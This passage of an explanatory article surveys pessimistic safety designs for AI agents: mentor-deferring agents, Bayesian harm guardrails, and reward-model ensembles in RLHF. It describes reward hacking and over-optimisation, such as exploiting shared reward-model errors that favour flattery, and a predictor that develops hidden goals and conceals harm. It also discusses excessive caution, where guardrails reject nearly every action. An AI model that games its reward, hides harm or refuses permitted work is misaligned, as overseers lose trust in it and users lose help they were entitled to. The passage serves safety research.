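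Pessimism alone would stop the agent from finding out whether the duplicates matter. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent. At each step the agent samples a world-model and a guess about the mentor's behaviour according to their probabilities, then calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount.

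Suppose β is 0.98 and the agent draws the first model and a mentor who would delete duplicates. The mentor would earn 0.7, but the agent is sure of earning only 0.4. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring. If the administrator then deletes the duplicates and nothing breaks, the third model loses its probability and the agent becomes less cautious.

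### Respect for precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the agent outperforms a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, because it learns to pick the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause a given event is at most

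(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a doomsday copy of that model, which makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The copy's prior probability is c × w. Until the event happens, both models fit the observations equally well, so the copy remains c times as probable as the true model. If β is high enough to include the copy, any action that triggers the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

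The designers don't have to describe the event or even recognise it. But they may need a β extremely close to 1. Suppose the agent has watched the mentor long enough that w is 0.5, and its prior halves for every extra bit in a model's program. For an event that takes 30 extra bits to describe, c is about one in a billion. To keep the risk below 1%, β must then be within about five trillionths of 1. At that setting the agent also takes doomsday copies seriously for harmless events of similar complexity, so it avoids useful new things as well as disasters.

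The theorem assumes that the true world is on the agent's list of models and that the mentor's policy is among the agent's guesses. It also assumes that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum and that the event is simple enough for models on the list to detect. Even under these conditions, the mentor may cause the event, and the agent is then free to repeat it.

The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach that performance. Cohen and Hutter note that bounds on lost reward are impossible in general environments because some mistakes are irreversible.

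Nobody could run the ideal agent. Cohen and Hutter suggest that it consider every world-model that a computer program can approximate, so that the true world is plausibly among them. The agent would then have to test infinitely many programs against its entire history and compare all policies under the worst of the models that remain. They say the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models, and they offer it as a guide for approximations.

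### Checking each action for harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a narrower task. The system it describes imposes a hard constraint by checking the actions that an agent proposes and rejecting any whose probability of harm might exceed a threshold. Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the motive is to assess each case as it arises, because safety tests are spot checks.

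The 2024 paper compares the agent's theories of the world to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can overrule that member's warning. But if the most pessimistic of the plausible members considers an action safe enough, the member who is right does too.

In the main bound, a theory is plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the plausible set at every step, and the highest harm estimate in the set is never below the true risk. The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. The data don't have to be independent, which is important because an agent's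 actions influence what it observes.

When the data are independent, a simpler rule is to use the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. That theory's estimate is also at least as high as the true risk, but only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes.

Suppose the three models of the storage system put the probability of serious harm from deleting duplicates at 0.1%, 2% and 90%, and the threshold is 5%:

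| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 3.1% | Allow |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.1 | 2% | Allow |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.01 | 90% | Reject |
| Highest product of probability and harm | 90% | Reject |

If the three theories started out equally probable, the guarantee holds with a probability of almost 97% for α = 0.01 and just under 70% for α = 0.1.

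The set can also contain different theories of what harm is. In one, the harm variable tracks whether harm has occurred, and in another it tracks whether someone has recorded it. The two fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so with a small enough α the set probably contains both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail could therefore reject even the first attempt at it.

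### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game with a ten-armed slot machine. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and its average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. A payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode and ends the game, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and there are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start.

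Over 10,000 games, the results depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

This only weakly supports the worst-case rule. The theorem gives a guarantee only if α is below 1/1,024, close to the values at which the guardrail blocks nearly everything. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true chance of exploding was 50%.

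Many games still ended in a loss with a 10% threshold, even when the guardrail had access to the hidden list. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%. Keeping the risk over a whole game below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per pull.

### The research programme since 2024

Using the bounds requires a system that can estimate the probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and would serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal safety case for its central component, the predictor. The training data would distinguish established facts from reports that someone made a claim, so that the predictor learns what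 is true and not just what people say. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

The 2026 guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by at least a set threshold. This rule depends more on the relative increase in risk than on the absolute increase. An increase from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 1.1 to the log-odds, while an increase from 30% to 40% adds 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds 50 times as much risk. The estimate also averages over theories, whereas the 2024 bound used the worst plausible one, so a low-probability theory that predicts disaster has less influence.

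The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals and conceals harm. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both are small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that.

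LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The theorem explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures harm by the ideal Bayesian estimate given the data, but does not show that this estimate recognises the relevant hazards. The 2024 bounds are therefore still more relevant for an agent that is simply ignorant of a hazard.

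### Penalties on learned rewards

Developers of language models can use a soft version of the same pessimism. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the predicted reward keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. One remedy is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree.

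Suppose ten reward models all give one answer a score of 6. Another answer gets 8 from eight of them and 2 from the other two:

| Rule | Undisputed answer | Disputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6 | 6.8 |
| Average minus a quarter of the variance | 6 | 5.2 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 2 |

Only the average favours the disputed answer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules are forms of the soft worst case from robust planning, applied to rewards instead of dynamics. The formula is −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where r is the reward and β sets the degree of pessimism. The average and the lowest score are its limits for very large and very small β, and the variance penalty is an approximation that is exact for normally distributed rewards. For the disputed answer, the variance penalty becomes too harsh at β = 0.5, where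 it gives 0.4, below any model's score, while the exact formula gives 2.8. With only five reward models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 70%.

In the first studies, ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not always eliminate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no over-optimisation under the two pessimistic rules when the system only had to pick the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning the rules reduced it, but eliminating it also took a small penalty for departing from the original language model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found that some over-optimisation remained because every ensemble member made some of the same errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

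Work from 2026 has improved the methods without removing that limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to give each reward a calibrated uncertainty estimate, which it then uses during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards where the models in an ensemble disagree and where human annotators disagree. With 10% to 30% random noise in the annotations, this method kept safety violations near zero, while violations rose steadily under the comparison methods. However, random noise is a favourable test because it creates the disagreement among models and among annotators that the method relies on.

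*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of n reward models are unbiased, the shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models would halve it. But models fine-tuned from the same base may share mistakes that adding more of them won't remove.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what shared mistakes do to the warning signal. For five reward models whose individual errors have a variance of 1, their formulas give:

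| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average score's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the reward models' errors become more alike, their average score gets less reliable but they disagree less, so a penalty on disagreement shrinks when it should grow. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every reward model overrates flattering answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if flattery really made answers one point better.

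Detecting an error shared by all the reward models requires an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two measures of different kinds, such as an exact automatic check and a separate AI judge. On current evidence, penalising disagreement between the reward models reduces over-optimisation but can't be relied on to prevent it.

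The world-model ensembles that agreed about clear ice had the same weakness. In theory, Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids it because its list, unlike an ordinary ensemble, includes a doomsday copy for every event its models can detect. These copies disagree with the true model exactly where there are no data.

### If the true model is missing

Cohen and Hutter's theorem and the 2024 bounds both assume that the true model of the world has nonzero prior probability. That assumption is harmless for Cohen and Hutter's enormous list of models, but a system that can run in practice needs a much smaller list, which probably omits the true model.

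Bengio and colleagues point out that with independent data, belief then settles on the theories whose predictions come closest to those of the true one. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because a theory can predict every ordinary day correctly and still be wrong about a rare disaster, and that error barely affects how well it fits the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest deriving bounds from partial theories instead, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision, but they list this as an open problem.

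They also ask how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate, which would be model exploitation again.

### If every option looks harmful

If the set of models is large enough, every action, including doing nothing, leads to disaster in at least one of them. The agent would then have no acceptable plan, like the robot that freezes in a crowd. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent defers to the mentor when the worst-case reward of every policy is zero. They prove that this happens only finitely many times if real rewards stay above a positive minimum. Deferring works only if the mentor is available in time and knows what to do.

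In the slot-machine experiment, the game ended harmlessly if the guardrail rejected every arm. Bengio and colleagues put excessive caution first on their list of open problems, because harmless actions may count as harmful under some simple theories, however much data the system collects. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

The 2026 guardrail partly avoids the problem by counting only the harm that an answer adds compared with withholding it. If both options are equally risky, the difference is zero and the system may answer. This treats withholding as the cautious choice, but an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation could injure patients by doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis, and that an agent that takes actions needs a conservative default when its proposal looks too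 risky.

The robot beside the drop has a safe default, which is to stand still. A general-purpose agent's default would have to be safe in situations that nobody has listed, so designing that default raises the same problem that pessimism was meant to solve.
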